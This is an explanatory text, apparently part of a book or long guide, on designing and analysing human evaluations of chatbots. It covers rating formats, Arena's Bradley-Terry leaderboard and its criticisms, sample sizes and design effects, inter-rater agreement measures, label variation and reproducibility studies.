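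The methods differed much more in the time they took. Participants needed an average of 26 minutes with the five-point scale, 33 with agreement, 38 with best-worst choice and 61 with pairwise comparison. Popp and colleagues estimate that an adequately sized study of the eight texts would cost €69 with the scale and €2,297 with pairwise comparison, mainly because the scale would need only 13 people instead of 187. They based these estimates on groups of five, so the true gap could be far smaller. Their pairwise task was also unusually long because participants compared every text with every other on every criterion, whereas a company with two chatbots needs only one comparison per question.

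The interviews were more informative than the rankings. Three of the five people who did pairwise comparisons found them tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim. Two of the five who could only agree or disagree wanted an option such as "partly true". Nine of the 20 had trouble judging whether a text was honest, partly because they thought honesty depended on what the author intended. The definitions probably made the task harder. The researchers had adapted several of them from a company's documentation for automatic metrics, and one defined "answer relevancy" as how relevant the *context* was to the question. All eight texts had the same context, so a rater who followed this definition literally would have given them all the same score.

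The same group studied the questionnaire itself in a preregistered study, with plans recorded in advance. For *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues analysed the difficulties of the 20 participants and redesigned the five-point version. In the original, raters had to hover over a small icon to see a definition, and clicking on it instead made the page jump to the top. They also had to scroll back and forth between the texts and the questions. The new version had an introductory page, fold-out definitions, texts that stayed on the screen and a verbal label for every point on the scale.

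On average, five new participants took about 16 minutes longer than the original five and wrote 177 words of comments instead of 52. They chose the middle rating 33 times instead of 59. Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the redesign made people think more carefully. This is plausible, but the new labels alone could have moved people away from the middle, and one slow reader can greatly change an average of five. The researchers also report that agreement between raters rose slightly, from 0.965 to 0.975, but the confidence interval they give for both figures, −0.18 to 0.26, contains neither. Even after the redesign, two of the five participants struggled to find the definitions, so putting a careful definition on the page doesn't guarantee that raters will use it.

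### Order, blinding and attention

An answer's position can influence whether raters choose it. Suppose 54% of raters pick the left-hand answer when two answers are equally good. If the chatbot company always puts the new version on the left, position alone could explain half of its lead over an even split. Choosing the side at random for each pair cancels this out on average. The company should also shuffle the order of the questions, so that the same ones don't always come last, when raters are most tired.

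Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, since many have opinions about the companies. Even with the labels removed, a chatbot may name its developer if asked, so researchers should check saved answers for such clues before the study starts.

Training can consist of a few practice items with explanations of the intended answers. It should teach raters what the question means without telling them what to prefer, or their agreement will only show that they learned the researchers' taste. A pilot run tests whether the instructions work. In the Fraunhofer study, the poor quality of some texts confused people during internal testing, so the researchers added a warning. But several rounds of testing didn't reveal how hard the definitions were to find, so it is worth watching a few outsiders use the questionnaire.

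An attention check is an item with an obvious answer, such as a question about asthma where one of the two answers to compare is about car insurance. Researchers should decide in advance how many failures exclude a rater. They shouldn't use items on which sensible people could disagree, because that would exclude raters for their opinions. Short sessions also help raters pay attention. The company's 20 pairs take about 40 minutes, and it could split them into two sessions at little extra cost.

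### From choices to a ranking

With two chatbots, the share of choices each one wins is enough. With 50 models, researchers can't have raters compare every pair often enough, and a model that wins 60% against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model solves this by giving every model a score *s*, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)))

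If the scores are equal, each model has a 50% chance of being chosen. A computer finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change them.

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds:

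s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

Leaderboards usually multiply this by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to convert it to the Elo scale used in chess. That puts A about 70 points ahead. But with only 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 50% to 70%, so the true lead could be anything from almost nothing to about 145 points.

The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If B also beats a third model, C, 60% of the time, the two odds of 1.5 multiply to 2.25, and A should beat C about 69% of the time. This assumes that preferences line up along a single scale. If people prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity, no set of scores can represent this cycle, and the ranking will not show it.

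### Arena and its leaderboard

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public voting site that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Visitors choose between two unnamed models or declare a tie. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard and gives less weight to comparisons that occur especially often.

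Arena gives visitors neither training nor a definition of "better", and it removes bad votes afterwards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter for repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of votes, and one for attempts to make a model reveal its identity, which affects less than 4%. Another filter removes votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons and found two new biases in the resulting votes. People favoured the reply on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model.

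With so many votes, the margins of error are small, but so are the differences between models' scores. In early September 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the rankings, the leading model had 1507 points, give or take 5, from 27,189 votes. The second had 1505, so the leader would win about 50.3% of their comparisons. By November 23, IT之家 reported, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488. By the formula above, Gemini would win only 56% of votes between the two, a much smaller advantage than the gap in rank suggests.

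### Style control

In August 2024, Arena's operators introduced a correction for visitors' preference for long and heavily formatted replies. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, they added differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model. With length alone, the probability that A wins depends on

s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

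where γ measures how strongly length influences votes. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words count for much more in a very short reply than in a long one. If γ were 0.6, a reply of 300 words would beat an equally good reply of 100 words 57% of the time. The calculation attributes this advantage to length instead of to the model. The full version also counts headings, lists and bold text.

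After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer replies may also be better, for instance because they explain their reasoning, so the correction could penalise a model for being thorough. Separating the effect of length from that of quality would require an experiment that varies the length of a reply without changing what it says. The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affects votes differently when models search the web, and it stopped correcting for style on that leaderboard. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for how long replies take to load.

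### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 model scored very well on Arena, but visitors had voted on a different version from the one Meta released. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They analysed about two million comparisons and found that some developers could test many unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on Arena, as the paper discloses.

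Picking the best score is a problem because every score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise, since the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is choosing the luckier one. With margins that wide, keeping the better of two identical copies raises the score by about 6 points on average, and keeping the best of 27 raises it by about 20.

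The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found gains of about 100 points from ten versions, though elsewhere in the paper they give 50 points from 20. Arena replied that the result depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had assumed. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Arena is probably closer to right about how much luck contributes. But even 11 points would have lifted the seventh-placed model of November 2026 to third. New votes also don't remove the advantage of choosing a version that Arena's visitors really prefer. Arena regards this as helping developers find their best model, which is true only if its visitors want what other users want.

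Singh and colleagues also object that large companies receive more of Arena's data, which they can use for training. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. Arena countered that open models account for 40.9% of comparisons, not 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Including models that can be downloaded but aren't fully open source brings the researchers' own estimate to 38.6%, so the two sides disagree little. In another experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena prompts. An AI model judged that test, as Arena pointed out, so the result doesn't show how much a score based on human votes would rise.

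Arena has since adopted some of the changes the researchers asked for. It publishes a list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked the score of a model it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. It still doesn't publish every score, which was the most important change. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them, and outsiders can't correct for tests they don't know about.

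*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, but it sells detailed analyses of its votes to companies whose models it ranks. It has also begun to rely less on votes. Since June 2026, it has ranked AI agents partly by what happens while people work with them, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to correct the agent.

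## How many ratings are enough, and what does disagreement mean?

Arena can collect tens of thousands of votes on a single model, but most researchers have to decide in advance how many ratings to pay for. The number they need depends on how small a difference they want to detect and how much ratings vary for reasons other than the system's quality.

Ratings in the chatbot study vary for four reasons. The new version may be better on headaches and worse on vaccines, so the result depends on which questions the study includes. Raters have different tastes. The same rater may choose differently on another day. And a chatbot usually answers the same question differently each time, so each saved answer is only one of many it could have given.

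Collecting more ratings reduces some sources of this variation more than others. If the company shows one saved pair to 50 more people, it learns more about that pair, but it still has one question and one draw from each version. New questions usually help most, because each also brings new draws. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in a model's estimated score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Running each question three times was therefore a poor use of the budget. Free-text health answers probably vary more between runs than multiple-choice ones, so differences between questions may make up a smaller share of the variance for the chatbot company.

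### Why 4,000 ratings are worth fewer

Suppose the company wants to detect a true preference of 55% for the new version. The *power* of a study is its probability of finding a statistically significant difference when there really is one, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They usually set the threshold for significance at 5%, so that a comparison of two equally good chatbots would wrongly find a difference one time in 20. For independent comparisons, the number needed is

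n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 783

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The 0.05 is the gap between 55% and 50%. Halving that gap roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed, to about 3,130.

With only 100 comparisons, the company would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting the 55% preference. A share has to reach about 60% to be significant in a sample that small, so any significant result in favour of the new version would show a lead at least twice the true one.

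The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that knowing one choice doesn't help predict another. The company's 4,000 ratings are not independent, because 200 people made 20 choices each, and a rater who likes long answers will pick the longer one in most of her 20 pairs. In the extreme case, where each rater chose the same version all 20 times, her ratings would contain no more information than a single rating, and the company would effectively have 200 observations.

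Statisticians describe this with a within-person correlation *r*, which is 0 if a rater's choices are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. The *design effect* is the factor by which the correlation inflates the number of ratings needed. With *m* ratings per person, it is

1 + (m − 1) × r = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

for 20 ratings each and a correlation of 0.1. The company therefore needs 783 × 2.9, or about 2,270 comparisons, which takes 114 raters. Its 4,000 ratings are worth about 1,380 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 58% grows from 1.5 points to 2.6.

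The new version still leads among the raters after this correction. But reweighting the ratings to match the patients' ages gave 48.5%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, mostly because the result depends so heavily on 30 older people. The true figure for patients could be anywhere from 45% to 52%, so the company doesn't know which version patients prefer.

Asking each person for more ratings helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.1, a rater's 20 choices are worth about seven independent ones, 40 choices are worth about eight, and no number of choices is worth more than ten. Adding raters has no such limit. The company can't know the correlation in advance, but it can estimate it from a pilot or an earlier study. It would need about 1,530 comparisons if the correlation were 0.05 and about 3,760 if it were 0.2.

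Choices about the same pair of answers are correlated too, since some pairs contain an obviously better answer. If *k* people rate each pair, and the correlation between their choices is 0.2, the design effect grows by (k − 1) × 0.2. The company could spread its 4,000 ratings in several ways:

| Design | Design effect | Equivalent independent comparisons | Margin of error on 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
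| 4,000 pairs, one rater each | 2.9 | 1,380 | ±2.6 points |
| 400 pairs, ten raters each | 4.7 | 850 | ±3.3 points |
| 20 pairs, all 200 raters | 42.7 | 94 | ±10 points |

The last row applies to claims about health questions in general. For claims about those 20 questions alone, the margin is again 2.6 points.

### False positives and mixed-effects models

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, showed that ignoring these correlations can lead researchers to find differences between systems that don't exist. They had 60 crowdworkers judge summaries of 100 news articles and estimated how much the judgements varied by rater and by article. They used these estimates to simulate studies of equally good systems. When three raters judged every summary, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40% of the simulated studies, compared with the nominal 5%. With 60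 raters, the rate was still about 8%.

They also surveyed 58 papers on summarisation systems from 2017 to 2019, which contained 95 studies with human raters. Most papers that tested for significance used tests that assume independent ratings. Only 26 of the 95 studies fully described how they had assigned raters to summaries. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether "100 summaries with three ratings each" involved three raters or 300, and so can't redo the test.

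A simple remedy is for the company to calculate the share of the 20 pairs in which each rater chose the new version, then treat the 200 shares as its data. Different raters' choices are independent as long as no two raters saw the same pairs.

Mixed-effects models are the fuller method. For the chatbot study, such a model might be

log odds of choosing the new answer = average preference + rater's leaning + pair's leaning

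The company wants to know the average preference, which statisticians call a *fixed effect*. The leanings of individual raters and pairs are *random effects*. Software treats the raters and pairs as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely the leanings vary in each. The more they vary, the larger the margin of error on the average preference. The model can handle raters who gave different numbers of ratings, and the company can add terms for age or for which answer was on the left. Steen and Markert used a version for seven-point scales in which raters could differ both in how harsh they were and in which system they preferred. But no model can make up for having too few raters, because with only three, the software has very little data for estimating how much people differ.

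*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used the same kind of model to judge typical studies. In its sample of experiments from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology, 57% collected three ratings per item and 69% used 100 items or fewer. In simulations with realistic variation between raters, a study with 100 items and three raters per item had adequate power only if the systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Most competing chatbots today probably differ by far less.

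### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often report how far their raters agree as evidence that the ratings are good. Suppose that two raters each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: safe** | 80 | 8 |
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 answers, so their raw agreement is 85%. But they would also agree often if they paid no attention, because both say "safe" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. Rater A calls 88% of the answers safe and Rater B 87%. If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree by chance on

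0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 ≈ 0.78

of the answers. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31

using unrounded figures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa is low here mainly because unsafe answers are rare. If the raters had agreed that 43 answers were safe and 42 were unsafe, and split the other 15 as before, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. Some statisticians consider this a defect of kappa and estimate chance agreement in other ways. Gwet's AC1, which is designed for cases where one category is much more common than the others, gives 0.81 for the table above. Bennett's S, which assumes that every category is equally likely, gives 0.70.

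The low kappa should concern a safety team, because the raters agreed on only five of the 20 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. High raw agreement about harmless answers doesn't help a team that wants to find the harmful ones. The best solution is to publish all four numbers in the table, so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they like.

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains in a review of agreement measures. It can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and different kinds of scale. It is

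α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

On a five-point scale, researchers can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. If the chatbot company had ten different people rate each of 400 pairs, it would need alpha, because no two raters would have seen all the same pairs. James writes that alpha equals Cohen's kappa when there are two raters and no missing labels. This is nearly right for the table above, where alpha is 0.318 and kappa is 0.314.

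Many papers translate these figures into words, most often using a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.31 is "fair" and 0.70 is "substantial". Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. The two versions of the safety example have the same raw agreement and get different descriptions only because unsafe answers are rarer in one, so a fixed threshold partly measures how common a category is. James cites critics who find such thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks. He also reports that a review of 591 language datasets found many whose creators gave a kappa without considering rare categories or sample size.

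Sample size matters because kappa has its own margin of error. In the safety example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.58, or from near chance to fairly good agreement. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) estimated margins of only 0.1 for 50 items and 0.05 for 400, but it used five-point ratings of chatbot replies, not yes-or-no judgements about something rare.

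Agreement also means little unless raters work independently. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other had a kappa of 0.98. For tweets they labelled more than a day apart, it was 33 points lower. A kappa of 0.98 is suspiciously close to perfect for judgements of sentiment, and annotators who work at the same moment may be sitting together and talking. The lower figure might therefore be a better measure of independent agreement, although the paper's title presents the gap as a difference in quality. Later batches were also the most spread out, so tiredness could explain part of the drop.

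Low agreement doesn't always make a study useless. Steen and Markert's raters had an alpha of only 0.22 when scoring the coherence of summaries. The researchers then repeatedly split the data into two halves, with different raters and different articles, and compared the average scores of the five sources of summaries. The correlation between the halves was 0.96. Individual differences largely cancelled out, so the study could rank the sources reliably even though it revealed little about any single summary.

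### More items or more raters per item

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between rating many items once and rating fewer items many times. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this to reviewing a restaurant, where a thousand people could each try one meal or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals.

For comparing two systems on average, the first approach is better. The table of designs for the chatbot study suggests this, and Steen and Markert confirmed it with their own data. When they kept the total number of ratings constant, one rating for each summary always matched or beat several ratings for fewer summaries. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends more workers per item, but this doesn't contradict their result because it added workers to a fixed set of items, which costs more.

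The answer changes if researchers want to know how well a model reproduces human judgements. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two models, one that answered like the human raters in a dataset and one with some random noise mixed in, and counted how many ratings a test needed to tell them apart. One or two ratings per item usually worked best when the test compared each model with the majority label, but the best number was usually far higher when it compared the full spread of opinion. For a dataset of social media comments rated for toxicity, the majority test needed 2,500 ratings, with one per comment. The test of the full spread needed only 1,000, with 120 for each of about eight comments.

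Eight comments are too few to represent social media, even if they separate two simulated models well. Korn and Welty conclude that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item, but this advice is for people who want to measure the range of opinion and doesn't apply to every comparison of chatbots. Korn and Welty also hadn't tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

In these simulations, each item had its own independent raters, but real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption by drawing repeatedly from real ratings. They drew new raters for every item in one version of the simulation and kept the same raters across items in the other. They again compared a model that matched the human ratings with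 one in which 30% of the responses had been altered at random.

Keeping track of which ratings came from the same person made the evidence weaker. For the DICES safety ratings, with 5,000 ratings and the majority label as the standard, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045, or from fairly convincing to borderline. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. For the toxicity comments, which the original raters had judged in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures and doubled on others. On a measure that compares the spread of opinion, the best number of ratings per item also rose, from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for the comments. A third dataset, D3code, has ratings of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries, but the researchers ran only the version with new raters for each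 item.

The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tested only certain numbers of ratings, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true factor could lie anywhere between two and ten. Still, the increase is in the direction the design effect predicts, and the study shows that the problem is large in real data. It also gives dataset owners a reason to publish an anonymous code for each rater.

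The right budget depends on the task. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on the same measure, the number of ratings needed to detect the same level of noise ranged from 200 to 10,000 across seven datasets. A small pilot is therefore a better guide than a number from another study. The chatbot company could also split its budget, collecting one rating for each of 3,600 pairs to get a precise average and ten ratings for each of 40 more to see how much people disagree.

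### Is disagreement an error or a real difference?

When raters disagree, some researchers look for the correct label and try to remove the rest as error. Others want to keep the disagreement and report it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for keeping it because it is informative.

Kraus and Kroll call unwanted variation *noise* and real differences in judgement *signal*, and expect most subjective tasks to contain both. This seems right, but a team still has to find out how much of the disagreement among its raters is noise.

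The most direct way to test whether disagreement is noise or a real difference between raters is to show them some items twice. Suppose that two raters choose the same answer from a pair 65% of the time, while a rater who sees a pair again repeats her choice 90% of the time. If everybody had the same preferences and differed only through random slips, two raters would agree about as often as each agrees with herself. The gap between 65% and 90% suggests stable differences between people. If self-agreement were also 65%, the disagreement would probably be noise.

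In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot responses were. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.61 for similarity of form but 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Yet raters were consistent with their own earlier ratings when they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. They apparently disagreed because they had different ideas of what makes two meanings similar, not because they were careless.

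Self-agreement varies between people and tasks. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and four students graded the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's two sets of grades had a weighted kappa of 0.82, while the least consistent student's was probably between 0.46 and 0.68. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each segment, three times over several months. Kappa between the expert's own labels was 0.17 to 0.29, although the expert had invented the labelling scheme. One person and three texts are weak evidence about people in general, but they show why a team should check self-agreement before it concludes that two experts who disagree hold different views.

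Asking raters to repeat a judgment costs money, and they may remember their first choice, which makes them look more consistent than they are. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) proposes a check that doesn't repeat any judgment. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. A rater who often breaks this rule may be choosing at random, or she may be judging one pair on accuracy and the next on tone, so a failed check is a reason to ask her about her choices rather than exclude her.

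Another test is to clarify the instructions. If disagreement falls after the team explains what "safe" means, some of it came from confusion. But agreement can also rise because raters have settled on a rule of their own. Lee and colleagues gave pairs of researchers the same short definitions of three qualities of chatbot replies. Two of the pairs discussed their ratings and rated again until their average kappa was above 0.7. One pair had come to judge "information content" by how specific a reply was, and the other by its length and correctness. Raters agreed well within each pair but much less across the two pairs. When Lee and colleagues gave each pair's guidelines to crowdworkers, kappa for information content was only 0.09 with one set and 0.20 with the other. A team that improves its instructions should therefore try them on raters who weren't part of the discussion.

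The third test is whether disagreement follows group lines. In DICES, Black raters were twice as likely as White raters to call the reply about the lynching tree unsafe, which random slips wouldn't explain. But disagreement without such a pattern isn't necessarily noise, because people of the same age, gender and ethnicity also have different views. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found that much of the disagreement came from individuals who were each fairly sure. Raters judged whether one sentence followed from another and could choose several labels if they were uncertain, but 83% of their responses had only one label. Some raters disagreed even on items that earlier raters had labelled unanimously, 12 of which the researchers had meant to use as quality checks. Unanimity in a small group is weak evidence that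 an answer is correct. If a fifth of all people would dissent, five raters will still be unanimous about a third of the time.

### What a majority vote discards

Many teams collect several ratings per item, keep the most common one and delete the rest. An answer that all ten raters call safe then gets the same label as one that only six of ten call safe. Anyone who later uses the dataset to test a chatbot or an automatic grader can't tell which answers the raters disagreed about.

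Majority voting can hide a problem. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, and 30% of people would find each one harmful. If the company collects five ratings per answer and takes the majority, it will label about 16 answers harmful. With 25 ratings per answer, it will label about two. The company has spent five times as much and is more confident that almost nothing is wrong, although 30% of people would still find each answer harmful. Averaging the individual ratings would give about 30% in both cases.

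A majority vote is reasonable when the question has a correct answer and raters make independent mistakes, as when a worker checks historical dates for a university team. If the company uses a majority vote to decide whether to release an answer, it can still keep the individual ratings, so that it can return to the answers that split its raters six to four and find out why.

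## Would another team get the same result?

Agreement between raters is evidence about one study only. All 200 people in the chatbot study read the same question on the same website, so they might have agreed even if a confusing instruction or software error had affected everyone. In a *reproduction*, a second team repeats the study with new raters and checks whether it gets the same result.

The figures will rarely match exactly. The company's 58% has a margin of error of 2.6 points, and a repeat would have its own, so chance alone could put the two results almost four points apart. A second result of 55% would confirm the finding, but if the second team got 48%, the teams would have to look for a difference in their methods or raters.

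### Looking for studies to repeat

ReproHum, a project led by researchers in Dublin and Aberdeen, set out to learn what makes human evaluations of language technology reproducible. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the problems the team met long before it recruited any raters. The team found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants. It set aside 61, for instance because a repeat would have needed doctors as raters or cost more than $2,000 in payments. Fewer than 5% of the other 116 contained enough information for others to repeat the study, and 59 didn't make clear how many people had taken part.

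The team emailed the researchers behind all 116 papers. Only 45 replied (39%), and 20 of those sent enough material to continue. The researchers who couldn't help had most often been graduate students who had since moved on, and nobody had kept the files. After several more rounds of questions, the team had complete information on experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

Belz and colleagues chose six of these experiments and found flaws in five. Some published scores made systems look better or worse than they were, and a randomisation error left items unshuffled. Some raters who had supposedly done equal amounts of work had done very different amounts. In one case, researchers gave attention checks to only some raters, and barred those who failed from further work but kept their earlier ratings. In another, they used a preferred rater's judgements instead of an average. Reiter (2023)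 goes further in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, writing that all the experiments the team examined closely had such problems.

Six experiments are a small sample, but their authors were willing to share their files, and there is little reason to think other studies were better. Readers of the published papers could not have spotted most of the errors. The team gave up its plan to copy the original studies exactly and decided to standardise and correct them first, then have two labs repeat each one.

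### How closely the repeats matched

The partner labs reported their results through ReproNLP, a regular exercise in repeating evaluations. Its 2025 round was probably the last. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new reproductions of six experiments, each limited to one quality of the text and one dataset.

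They measure how far apart the scores are with a coefficient of variation. For two studies, this is almost exactly the gap between the scores as a percentage of their average, once the scale has been shifted to start at zero. In one experiment, the original raters gave a system 4.71 out of 5 for readability and the new raters gave it 3.85. Shifted from a scale of 1 to 5 to one of 0 to 4, these become 3.71 and 2.85:

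(3.71 − 2.85) / 3.28 ≈ 26%

Belz and colleagues rate values up to about 10 as good, 10 to 30 as medium and more than 30 as poor. They also count how many pairs of systems keep the same order as before.

| What raters judged | Raters in each repeat | Variation in scores | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four summaries is most informative, and which least | 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
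| Which of two texts is closer in meaning to the source | 120 | 4 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| How well a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Which of two summaries is better overall | 4 | 34 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether a scientific definition contains an error | 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |

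The readability experiment shows why the two measures can differ. The new raters were stricter about every system but ranked them in the same order. This would weaken a claim that a system's questions are highly readable, but not a claim that it beats another system. The other failures were more serious. In the experiment on rewritten sentences, the system that originally came first came last in the repeat. In the one on definitions, the two original raters agreed that one system made errors in 16% of its definitions and another in 67%. The two new raters put these figures at 57% and 54%. When the organisers gave the same task to language models, the models ranked the systems as the original raters had. The new raters may therefore have been unusual, but two raters per study are too few to tell.

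Belz and colleagues also list the results of all 26 measures that labs repeated between 2023 and 2025. By their thresholds, 8 reproduced well, 13 moderately and 5 poorly. Experiments with many raters or few possible answers usually did better. Seven of the nine measures with a variation below 11 offered raters three options or fewer. Measures that asked raters to choose between outputs had an average variation of 16, compared with 23 for those that asked them to score each output separately. These are only tendencies, because experiments with many raters often asked simple questions too.

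The two worst results came from tasks in which raters counted things, with a variation of 85 for factual contradictions in a text and 150 for redundancies. Part of the reason is that the same absolute difference is a larger percentage of a smaller average. If raters find an average of 0.5 contradictions per text in one study and 1 in the other, the results differ by 67%, whereas averages of 5 and 5.5 supported facts differ by only 10%. In the study where raters counted contradictions, the variation for supported facts was only 12.

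### Raters have to understand the task

Counting redundancies also had a simpler problem. In *Human eval*, Reiter describes a text that stated twice that a pub was in the "low price range". Raters could reasonably count this as one, two or three redundancies. In another experiment, a system defined "etchplain", a geological term, as "see etchplain". The definition is useless, but raters disagreed about whether it was fluent, and the few examples in their instructions didn't cover such a case.

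According to Reiter, labs that took part in the 2024 round often remarked that raters must understand what they are supposed to judge. Researchers can easily overlook this because the task makes sense to them. A better definition may not be enough, as one lab improved its definition of fluency and saw little benefit. Reiter suggests running a pilot and working with a group of experts to agree on what they are measuring. He expects the problem to be worse for complex qualities such as the safety of health messages, where he also thinks human judgement is hardest to replace.

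### Common law annotations

When members of a team agree on a definition among themselves, it can diverge from the one another team uses, a problem Lee and colleagues call "common law annotations". In a common law system, judges' decisions on individual cases become rules for later ones, and the rules of two countries can drift apart. The two pairs of researchers similarly came to give "information content" different meanings as they settled one borderline case after another.

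Four more pairs in the experiment discussed their ratings but moved on to new items each time, and none reached the target for agreement. The pairs still differed in how they judged whether a chatbot's reply was "humanlike". Two pairs ignored the preceding conversation, so a reply that merely repeated the other person's words could get a high score. The other two considered the conversation and gave such a reply a lower score.

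Crowdworkers who later used these four pairs' guidelines reproduced some of the differences. For humanlikeness, kappa averaged 0.37 among workers with the same guidelines and 0.22 among workers with different ones. The gap was smaller for appropriateness (0.42 and 0.38), probably because all the groups had taken it to mean making sense in context. Private conventions seem to reduce agreement most when a word's everyday meaning gives raters little guidance.

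Selecting raters for agreement may have a similar effect. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tested 200 crowdworkers on judging summaries and kept 12. To pass, workers had to match the researchers' ratings with at most one mistake, then complete about an hour of further work. The 12 agreed with each other more than three researchers did on the same task, but matched expert judgements less well than the team had expected. A second team could select its own 12 workers, get equally high agreement and still reach a different result.

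### What papers report about their raters

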